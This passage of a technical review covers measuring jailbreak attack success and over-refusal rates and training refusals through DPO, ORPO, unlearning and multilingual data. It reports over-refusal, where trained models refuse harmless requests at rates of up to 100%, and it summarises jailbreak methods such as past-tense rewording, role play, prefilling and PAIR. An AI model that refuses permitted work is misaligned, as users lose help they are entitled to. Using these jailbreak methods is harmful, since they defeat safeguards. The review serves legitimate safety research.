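Answers that are garbled or cut off should stay in the denominator. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts them as harmful compliance if they contain harmful help and otherwise as neither compliance nor refusal, so the refusal rate and the ASR may not add up to 100%. Measuring the over-refusal rate requires a judge that recognises refusals, because one that only checks for harm would mark a needless refusal as safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a rubric for harmless requests that gives refusals the lowest of five grades.

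Human labels also allow a tester to correct the ASR for judge error. Suppose the judge flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is θ, the measured rate r and the corrected rate are:

r = θs + (1 − θ)f, so θ = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases its correction on these two error rates and recommends confidence intervals that allow for chance in both the test answers and the human-labelled sample. Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest the simpler correction of multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier flagged about 16% of harmless answers. If only 5% of a model's answers were harmful, this classifier would flag about 20%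 of them all. Multiplying that 20% by Gao's measured precision of 0.835 would give 17%, while the formula above would give the true 5%.

The formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the human-labelled sample. Maple and colleagues report that their judge flagged 37.9% of harmless answers in the labelled sample, but only 18.65% of all answers to jailbreak prompts on the benchmark. If it had flagged harmless answers at the same rate on the benchmark, it would have flagged more than 18.65% of all answers even if none were harmful, so the sample's error rate cannot apply there. The sample probably contained answers that were harder to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates fits every model in a comparison.

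### One test, several success rates

The past-tense test of GPT-4o shows how much the ASR depends on the judge and the number of tries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran it at temperature 1, so the model's answers could vary between tries. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded at least once in 20 tries according to each of three judges, with 95% Wilson intervals, which show the uncertainty in each proportion.

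| Judge | Successful requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 of 100 | 80–93% |
| Word matching | 73 of 100 | 64–81% |
| Llama-3 70B | 65 of 100 | 55–74% |

The intervals show roughly how much the result might change with another 100 requests of the same kind. They don't include judge error, which is why the intervals for the GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B judges don't overlap even though the requests were the same.

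With one try per request, the success rate was 57%, but 12 of the 100 requests failed on all 20 tries. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of a given request failing all 20 would be 0.43²⁰, or about 1 in 20 million. Even a request with a 10% chance per try would succeed at least once in 20 tries about 88% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have withheld harmful content nearly every time on some requests, either by refusing or by giving a harmless answer to a question whose meaning had changed in rewording.

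*The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts SABER, a method that uses a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies between requests, and predicts the success rate after many tries from the results of fewer tries. The Beta distribution that matches GPT-4o's 57% and 88% is U-shaped, with most requests close to either 0% or 100%. Two figures are too few to confirm this shape, but they are enough to rule out every request having the same chance of success.

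Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, then 33% of requests that never receive a harmful answer will count as successes after 20 tries. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem in an attack that samples many answers. In one comparison, the attack had the highest ASR of those tested, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

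The harmful-answer rate over several tries depends on how they are combined as well as how many there are. If each answer to a request has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of N answers is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which rises with N. The chance that even the safest of N answers is harmful is pᴺ, which falls with N. With p at 50% and five answers, these chances are 97% and 3%. The first ("any of N") applies to a user who keeps trying, and the second ("safest of N") to a system that writes several answers and shows only the safest. Researchers call both "best of N", so a rate reported under that name is ambiguous unless the rule is stated.

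### Comparing models and kinds of shift

A comparison of two models should test both on the same requests and count those on which only one of them fails. Suppose an old version of a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests and a new version to 12. Both versions fail on 11 requests, only the old version fails on nine, and only the new version fails on one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so this split is fairly good evidence of improvement. The improvement would look doubtful from the separate 95% intervals alone, because they overlap (13–29% and 7–20%).

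When each request is tried several times, the tester computes each model's rate for each request and then compares those rates. Jordan estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling whole requests 10,000 times, because repeated tries of one request are not independent evidence. Adding new requests improved precision more than repeating existing ones did.

A comparison of training methods also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which control random choices such as the order of the examples. *The Great Pretender* cites earlier work in which safety scores after fine-tuning varied a surprising amount with randomness and trivial changes in procedure. Testing one trained model on more requests cannot measure that variation. The tester should report every run, because the best run shows only what the method can achieve with luck.

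An average over several kinds of shift can hide a serious weakness. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the overall rate of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts was 18.65%, but the rate reached 35.7% for role-play and template prompts and stayed below 15% for encoding changes and small wording changes. A report should therefore give the rate for the worst shift, with its interval, next to the average. The interval matters because the highest of several rates measured on small samples tends to be above the true rate. For example, if the true failure rate is 10% on all seven shifts and each is tested with 20 requests, the chance of measuring 25% or more on at least one shift is about one in four.

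The ASR on direct requests should appear alongside these figures. Three of the eight models in the same benchmark gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts than to direct requests. The models may have detected the jailbreaks or been unable to interpret them, or the judge may have missed harmful answers in an unusual format. Testing harmless requests written in the same form as the jailbreaks can help distinguish these explanations.

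### What a report should state

Bin Safi lists eight disclosures for jailbreak tests, including the judge's full instructions and the number of answers in each class. For a test of refusals on shifted requests, a report should state at least:

- the exact version of the model, its system prompt and any separate filters that were active;
- the judge's version and full instructions, its error rates on human-labelled answers, and the number of answers in each class;
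- the number of tries per request, the rule for combining them, and the temperature of both the model and the judge;
- the number and source of the requests, and how the tester counted partial, garbled and cut-off answers;
- the ASR on direct requests, on each shift and on average, with intervals;
- the over-refusal rate on harmless requests in the same forms, with an interval and from the same version of the model;
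- the result for each training seed, if the report compares training methods.

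## Training refusals by preference optimisation

In a training pair for the question about the neighbour's house, the preferred answer might offer to help phone the neighbour, and the rejected one might explain how to get past the lock. DPO rewards a model only for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A model can do this even as the refusal itself becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. In some experiments, DPO has made models refuse less.

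### The DPO loss

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measures how far training has moved the probability of each answer away from it. For a request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the margin is

m = [log p(r|x) − log p₀(r|x)] − [log p(h|x) − log p₀(h|x)]

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the reference model. The first bracket is the change in the refusal's log-probability since training began, and the second is the same change for the harmful answer. The margin starts at 0 and grows as the refusal gains on the harmful answer. The loss for the pair is

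L = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant β sets how large the margin must be before the loss comes close to zero.

The gradient of this loss determines how strongly each pair changes the model. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference terms stay constant during training, so the chain rule gives

∇L = −β σ(−βm) [∇log p(r|x) − ∇log p(h|x)]

Training moves against this gradient, pushing the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer. Both pushes are weighted by σ(−βm), which shrinks as the margin m grows.

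| Margin | Loss, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.27 |

A pair that has reached a margin of 10 keeps about a seventy-fifth of its starting weight when β is 0.5, and more than half when β is 0.1. The weight depends only on the training pairs, so training nearly stops once their margins are large, even if the model still answers the same question in the past tense or in Korean.

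A large margin doesn't guarantee that the refusal has become more likely. Suppose the refusal's log-probability falls by 2 during training and the harmful answer's falls by 12. The margin is −2 − (−12) = 10, so with β at 0.5 the loss is nearly zero, but the refusal is now e⁻², or about 14%, as likely as before. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, the probability these two answers lost has gone to other answers. The loss is the same whether those are other refusals, which change little for the user, or other harmful answers, which make the model less safe.

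### How DPO can make a model refuse less

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They first produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

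This happens because a model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with that word's vector. A DPO step moves the state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected words. Any other word's score rises in proportion to how well its vector lines up with that difference. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

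Razin and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusals in two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They had each model generate two answers to each SORRY-Bench request. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a separate reward model to choose between them. Training on these pairs with DPO instead cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates on requests not used in training fell by similar amounts.

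In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Such a pair contains no information about whether to refuse, but it starts with the same weight of 0.5 as any other. Training is meant to make one refusal more likely and a very similar one less likely, but it can make both less likely. Razin and colleagues found the same damage when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. Anyone who uses DPO to improve a model that already refuses is likely to have this problem, because both of the model's answers to a request will often be refusals.

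Their remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar inside the model. They score each pair by

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the words of the preferred answer, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ is their inner product. A high score means that the two answers look alike to the model. On general preference data, groups of pairs with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred answers, whereas counting differences in the text did not predict the loss.

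For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length and kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented this fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have the highest scores, so keeping only pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer would filter the data with less compute.

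These models were from 2024 and had two and eight billion parameters. The mechanism does not depend on their age, but how large its effect would be in a current model is unknown. The failure also appeared on the training requests, so a trainer who tested only past-tense requests might wrongly blame the tense. Plotting the log-probability of the refusals during training, separately from the margin, would reveal the failure.

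### SFT, written reasoning and ORPO compared

ORPO includes an SFT term from the start. Its loss is

L = −log p(r|x) − λ log σ(log [o(r) ÷ o(h)]), where o(y) = p(y|x) ÷ (1 − p(y|x))

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the refusal. In the earlier example, the refusal's log-probability fell by 2, which would raise this term by 2. The second term compares the odds of the two answers and needs no reference model. DOOR, a dual-objective method, instead uses separate losses for the refusal and the harmful answer.

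In a paper published in September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning and ORPO, starting from base models, which have had no chat training. They tested the models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 from StrongREJECT in seven forms such as role play and simple encodings, and the harmless prompts from XSTest. The first two rows for each model give the ASR and the third gives the over-refusal rate, all in per cent.

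| Model and test | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
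| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Training with ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, although its lead over training on reasoning was within the margin of error for Qwen3-8B on StrongREJECT. All three ORPO models also refused fewer harmless prompts than their plain SFT counterparts. But the ORPO version of Gemma still refused nearly a third of harmless prompts, while the version trained on reasoning refused almost none.

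ORPO was trained on different data from SFT, although the paper describes the data as matched. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO used 11,179 preference pairs from BeaverTails, apparently without the harmless prompts. Safety examples therefore made up a fifth of the SFT data and perhaps all of ORPO's. A fair test would train SFT on the preferred answers from the same 11,179 pairs.

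ORPO also appears to have reduced the models' general ability. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A model weakened this much may be less able to write a useful harmful answer, which would lower its ASR even if it recognised harm no better. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Janiak and colleagues in which ORPO's safety generalised worst of the methods compared. The evidence for ORPO is promising, but it doesn't yet show whether the improvement comes from the loss function or the training data.

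Training on written reasoning changed how the models represent refusal internally more than training on preference pairs did. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted each model's average activations (its internal values) on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction" at each layer. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. In Llama and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were strongest in the middle layers and then weakened, while the reasoning direction grew gradually stronger through the network.

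They also replaced parts of a model's activations on a harmful request with those from a harmless one, to find which parts affected refusal. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from one attention head, a component that moves information between words. After training on reasoning, it came from a late MLP block, a component that processes each position separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, by contrast, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all three methods.

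Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma were vulnerable to role play and persuasion because their refusals depended on a few attention heads. This explanation fits Llama better than Gemma, because the researchers' own measurements showed that the effect was spread evenly across Gemma's components after SFT. The refusal direction is also an unreliable guide to robustness, since ORPO's direction resembled SFT's but ORPO's attack success rate was much lower. Each result comes from one training seed, and two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma model gave different outcomes on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

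### Mislabelled pairs and other benchmarks

The gradient weight causes another problem when some pairs are mislabelled. Suppose an annotator has marked the answer explaining how to get past the lock as preferred. As the model learns from the other pairs to refuse, this pair's margin becomes negative and its weight rises towards 1, giving it more influence than the correctly labelled pairs.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, found that a small share of pairs came to dominate the updates as DPO continued, and they propose two corrections. Write s for βm. After the first 30% of training, the method mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed pair:

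mixed loss = −(1 − w) log σ(s) − w log σ(−s)

The mixing weight w is zero for most pairs and above zero for a few with strongly negative margins. In the main experiments, its average over a batch could not exceed 0.3. The second correction lowers each loss above the 70th percentile of its batch part of the way to that level.

A negative margin can also mean the pair is difficult rather than mislabelled, and difficult pairs may be the ones a model most needs to learn from. When Liu and colleagues removed the highest losses instead of softening them, the model refused more harmless requests and scored lower on general ability.

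They trained four base models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and tested them on four collections from other sources. The table gives Llama-3-8B's ASR in per cent, first as judged by MD-Judge and then by Nemotron Safety Guard. Dr.DPO is an earlier variant that also limits the effect of high-loss pairs.

| Test set | Base | SFT | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
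| Do-Not-Answer | 54.6 / 12.4 | 53.5 / 33.5 | 14.2 / 7.8 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.1 |
| HarmBench | 87.5 / 23.5 | 93.5 / 81.5 | 41.0 / 28.5 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.1 / 19.9 | 69.3 / 47.5 | 23.1 / 10.3 | 4.6 / 0.4 | 4.2 / 0.4 |
| Salad Bench | 73.1 / 23.3 | 75.1 / 58.7 | 31.6 / 19.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 3.3 / 0.5 |

CompassDPO did far better than plain DPO, but on this model Dr.DPO did almost as well. The gap between CompassDPO and Dr.DPO was larger on Pythia-2.8B, the smallest and oldest of the four models. Plain DPO's ASR on HarmBench fell by more than half when scored with MD-Judge but rose by five points when scored with Nemotron.

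SFT made the model worse on most of these tests, probably because it trains the model to copy the preferred answer in each PKU-SafeRLHF pair, which is only the safer of the two and may still be harmful. DPO instead learns from the difference between the answers.

Liu and colleagues call the four collections out-of-distribution because their prompts differ from the training set in style and in the harms they cover. They did not separately test any one kind of rewording, such as putting requests in the past tense, so the results show that refusals carried over to other datasets but not which rewordings the models can handle. Part of the improvement may also come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds. On harmless requests chosen to be difficult, all the aligned versions of Llama-3.2-3B had high over-refusal rates. CompassDPO's rate was higher than plain DPO's but lower than Dr.DPO's.

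### Preference tuning under other changes of domain

On tasks unrelated to harm, preference optimisation also loses some of its effect outside the training domain. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. A judge model compared each summary with a reference summary, and the win rate is the percentage of cases in which it preferred the trained model's version. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and a reward model scores them against one another.

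| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO specialise too much in their training domain. They suggest that repeated training on a fixed set of pairs strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in that set, while GRPO keeps producing new answers. But DPO did about as well as GRPO on news articles, and it kept about 22 of the 30 points it had gained over SFT on Reddit posts, so the gap between domains alone makes it look worse than it was. Someone choosing a method for refusals should also compare the ASR on shifted requests directly, because a model with a small gap can be equally bad on both kinds of request.

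The size of the loss depends on the task. Models trained on answers to engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions, although their win rates were three to four points lower when the judge also checked whether the style suited cooking.

In the safety test, Karouzos and colleagues trained on cybercrime and tested on violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime data produced safe answers to only 43.9% of the cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of the violence prompts. The model had barely learned to refuse cybercrime requests, so there was little to carry over to requests about violence.

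OLMo-3-7B showed a failure similar to the one Razin and colleagues found. After SFT on a stronger model's answers to prompts about violence, 95.6% of its responses to such prompts were safe. Adding DPO, with those same answers as the preferred responses, cut this to 63.1%, while with ORPO it stayed above 95%. Likelihood displacement could explain the drop. The rejected responses were the dataset's original answers, some of which may also have been safe.

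### From English to other languages

Preference tuning in English can also reduce toxic output in many other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then had them continue toxic prompts in 17 languages. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama-3-8B. The same neurons responded to toxic prompts in different languages, so training that reduced their activity in English also reduced toxicity in other languages. Toxicity generally fell more in languages whose sentences the model could match more accurately with their translations.

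A model can avoid a toxic continuation by writing something milder, without recognising or declining a harmful request. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on refusing malicious instructions had found only limited transfer from English to other languages, even Chinese.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested refusals directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (June 2026). Their dataset, RefusEU, pairs refusals with harmful answers in 12 European languages. They took versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed refusals by deleting the refusal direction, and retrained these models by DPO on different sets of languages. The table gives the average ASR in per cent for six languages with plentiful training text, including English and German, and six with less, such as Slovenian and Latvian.

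| Training data | Pairs | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six languages with more text | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. The results for the 70B model support this, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The results for the 8B model do not, since its attack success rate in the less-resourced languages was lower after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages. Even on the 70B model, English-only training removed most of the harmful answers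 in those languages.

The set with all twelve languages has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so the 70B model's improvement could come from the amount of data as well as the languages. Deleting one direction may also leave other traces of the original multilingual safety training in place. If English DPO reactivated those traces, the experiment overstates how far refusals would spread in a model that had never learned them. Because the preferred answer in every pair is a refusal, the study also needs to report how often the model refuses harmless requests, but its listed measures do not include this.

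The internal evidence suggests when to expect refusals to transfer between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that models use much the same refusal direction across languages in which they refuse reliably. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines languages in which they do not refuse reliably. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Internally, its refusals in Belarusian also resembled its English refusals much more closely than its responses in Bashkir or Tajik did.

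Before any further safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced too little usable text in Hausa, a major West African language, to be harmful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the model refused all 500 harmful Hausa requests at this stage. But the judge rated 96.2% of these responses as low in quality, and some of the printed examples are incoherent text with no refusal in them.

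Lemofouet and colleagues then trained the model on Hausa data, so their study does not test transfer from English. After SFT on 3,000 human-corrected examples, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, close to the untrained model's 9.6%. But DPO also undid most of the gain in fluency, lowering the quality score for responses to harmful requests from 0.238 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that DPO's relative objective gives no incentive for fluent Hausa. The same drop would occur if DPO displaced the fluent refusals learned in SFT.

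Lemofouet and colleagues also added 7,000 machine-translated examples, which cut the over-refusal rate after SFT to 24.5% but made almost no difference after DPO. They attribute the small effect after DPO to the added pairs, in which both answers were safe. Razin and colleagues found that training on similar pairs reduced refusals, but the Hausa test could not have detected such a drop because its judge marked every response as safe.

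The findings on language are consistent with each other if refusals transfer better to languages that a model handles more like English. English refusal training would then help more in Slovenian and Belarusian than in Tajik. The type of task probably matters too, since lowering the probability of toxic words may require less understanding than recognising a harmful request. Neither factor explains why English-only training left a larger gap in the 70B model than in the 8B one. A larger model may be better at writing harmful answers in Slovenian, but the two models also started from different edited versions.

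Some of the disagreement may come from how judges score incoherent answers. The Hausa study counted them as safe, while a judge that looks for compliance could count them as failures to refuse. Measuring transfer to a new language would require training on equal numbers of English and target-language preference pairs, reporting incoherent answers separately, and checking that the model can answer harmless requests in that language.

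## Training refusals by unlearning harmful answers

Unlearning starts from the answer instead of the request. A trainer who wants a model to withhold a way past the neighbour's lock collects answers that explain one, and trains the model to make them less likely. Researchers use the word "unlearning" for three different aims:

- Suppression makes particular harmful answers improbable.
- Erasure removes the knowledge behind them, so that the model cannot give a working method in any form.
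- Refusal gives the user a clear response that withholds the method.

Unlearning can make a particular harmful answer unlikely, remove the knowledge behind it, or teach the model to refuse, and a method can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a model could give almost no probability to one description of how to open a lock and still write another. It could lose the knowledge and, instead of refusing, invent a method that doesn't work. It could also refuse while still knowing how to open the lock.

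### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on an answer, and gradient ascent raises it. For a request x and a harmful answer h, this means minimising

L = log p(h|x), with gradient ∇L = ∇log p(h|x)

The gradient carries a constant weight of 1, however unlikely the answer has already become.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes that weight fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained it by removing the preferred answer from the DPO loss. Write d for the change in the harmful answer's log-probability since training began, d = log p(h|x) − log p₀(h|x), where p₀ is the reference model. The loss is

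L = −(2/β) log σ(−βd) = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βd))

Its derivative with respect to d is (2/β) × β exp(βd) ÷ (1 + exp(βd)), which simplifies to 2σ(βd). The reference model doesn't change, so ∇d = ∇log p(h|x), and

∇L = 2σ(βd) ∇log p(h|x)

NPO therefore pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, with a weight of 2σ(βd) instead of 1.

| Change in log-probability, d | NPO weight, β = 0.5 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
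|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 1 |

As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The constant weight makes gradient ascent destructive. A log-probability can fall without limit, so the loss never reaches a minimum, and training keeps changing parameters that the model also uses to answer harmless questions. In a simple classifier, the gradient for an answer with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest when the answer's probability is already near zero. For logistic regression, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

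They saw the same difference in Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They tried to make the model behave as if it had never trained on some of those authors. With gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. When they removed a tenth of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data was the only method that passed their test of forgetting and kept most of the model's ability. The test required the model's answers to be statistically indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without those authors, which doesn't show that the two models are the same.

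A small NPO weight doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped giving the harmful content. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely. But an answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so if that fall is spread evenly over a 200-word answer, each word is still about 95% as likely as before. By then NPO has nearly stopped lowering the answer's probability, and the model may still write a slightly different version. SimNPO, a variant without a reference model, divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

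Answers also differ in how quickly a model unlearns them. *BalDRO* (Shao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that NPO unlearned some TOFU answers too much and left others almost intact. Its method gives more weight to the answers with the highest loss and improved NPO's forgetting score by more than 20%.

### What takes the place of the unlearned answer

As with DPO, probability taken from a harmful answer goes to other answers, and neither gradient ascent nor NPO specifies which. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, attribute the gibberish and invented facts that often follow unlearning to this lack of a specified replacement. On TOFU, the model trained with NPO and retained data gave fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors. False answers are acceptable in a privacy test, because a model that had never read about the authors would also have to guess.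 But a user who asks about the neighbour's lock would get an invented method, which some judges would count as harmful.

Trainers therefore add two terms to the loss. A refusal term trains the model to refuse the harmful requests, and a retain term trains it on helpful answers to ordinary requests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, removed each term in turn from their Safe Unlearning method. Without the refusal term, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Without the retain term, Llama's score on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers out of 10, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 67.4% to 66.3%, so a trainer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

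A replacement can also be too broad. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a method that changes a model's internal states instead of the probabilities of its answers. They trained Llama-3-8B to shift these states when processing texts about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, either in a random direction or in the direction associated with refusal.

| Llama-3-8B | Dangerous-knowledge questions correct | MMLU | Harmless instructions refused |
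|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Random direction | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal direction | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The two directions removed similar amounts of measured knowledge, but the refusal direction made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test. This may be because the retained data came from Wikipedia and contained no examples of helpful answers to instructions. On another model, Zephyr-7B, the refusal rate on harmless instructions rose less, from 8.6% to 37.5%. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may hide knowledge without erasing it.

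### Safe Unlearning and unseen harmful requests

Safe Unlearning combines an NPO-style term with the refusal and retain terms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained models on 100 of HarmBench's harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and on 1,000 ordinary conversations. They used no jailbreak prompts in training, then tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests, both plain and in several kinds of jailbreak.

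The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent. The first four columns are attack success rates on the unseen requests, and the last is the over-refusal rate on XSTest. The written jailbreaks are ten fixed prompts, such as role-play prompts. In a prefilled test, the tester writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues from it. PAIR is an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's answers. Circuit Breaker trains the model so that its internal states on harmful answers move away from their original direction.

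| Method | Direct | Written jailbreaks | Prefilled | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain data only | 25.0 | 67.8 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| SFT | 17.0 | 54.3 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14.0 | 35.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 15.0 | 29.6 |

On Mistral-7B, Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of written jailbreaks on unseen requests from 74.2% to 1.7%, while over-refusal rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. It cut the same success rate to below 1% on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

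The comparison makes the improvement look larger than a trainer should expect, because the baseline models had also trained on the ordinary conversations, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge may have weakened the models' existing refusals. DPO with a small β did about as well as Safe Unlearning, and both methods made harmful answers extremely unlikely, even for unseen requests. The results therefore support greatly reducing the probability of harmful answers more than they support one particular loss.

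Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that unlearning carries over to unseen requests because harmful answers resemble one another. Jailbreaks change the request much more than the answer. A burglar might ask how to open a lock directly or through a scene in a novel, but a useful answer would describe much the same steps. A model trained with SFT has to recognise each form of the request, while unlearning lowers the probability of the steps themselves. Answers to different harmful requests also share eager openings and actions such as using a false identity. In plots of Llama's internal states, harmful answers formed a group separate from harmless ones.

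The plots fit this explanation, but no experiment tested it by varying how similar the answers were. The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful answers used in training and those used to measure how unlikely such answers had become, so part of the measured change may reflect that model's style. If the explanation is right, unlearning should help less when the answer changes along with the request. For example, a Korean explanation of the lock shares few words with the English one, but this study did not test translated requests.

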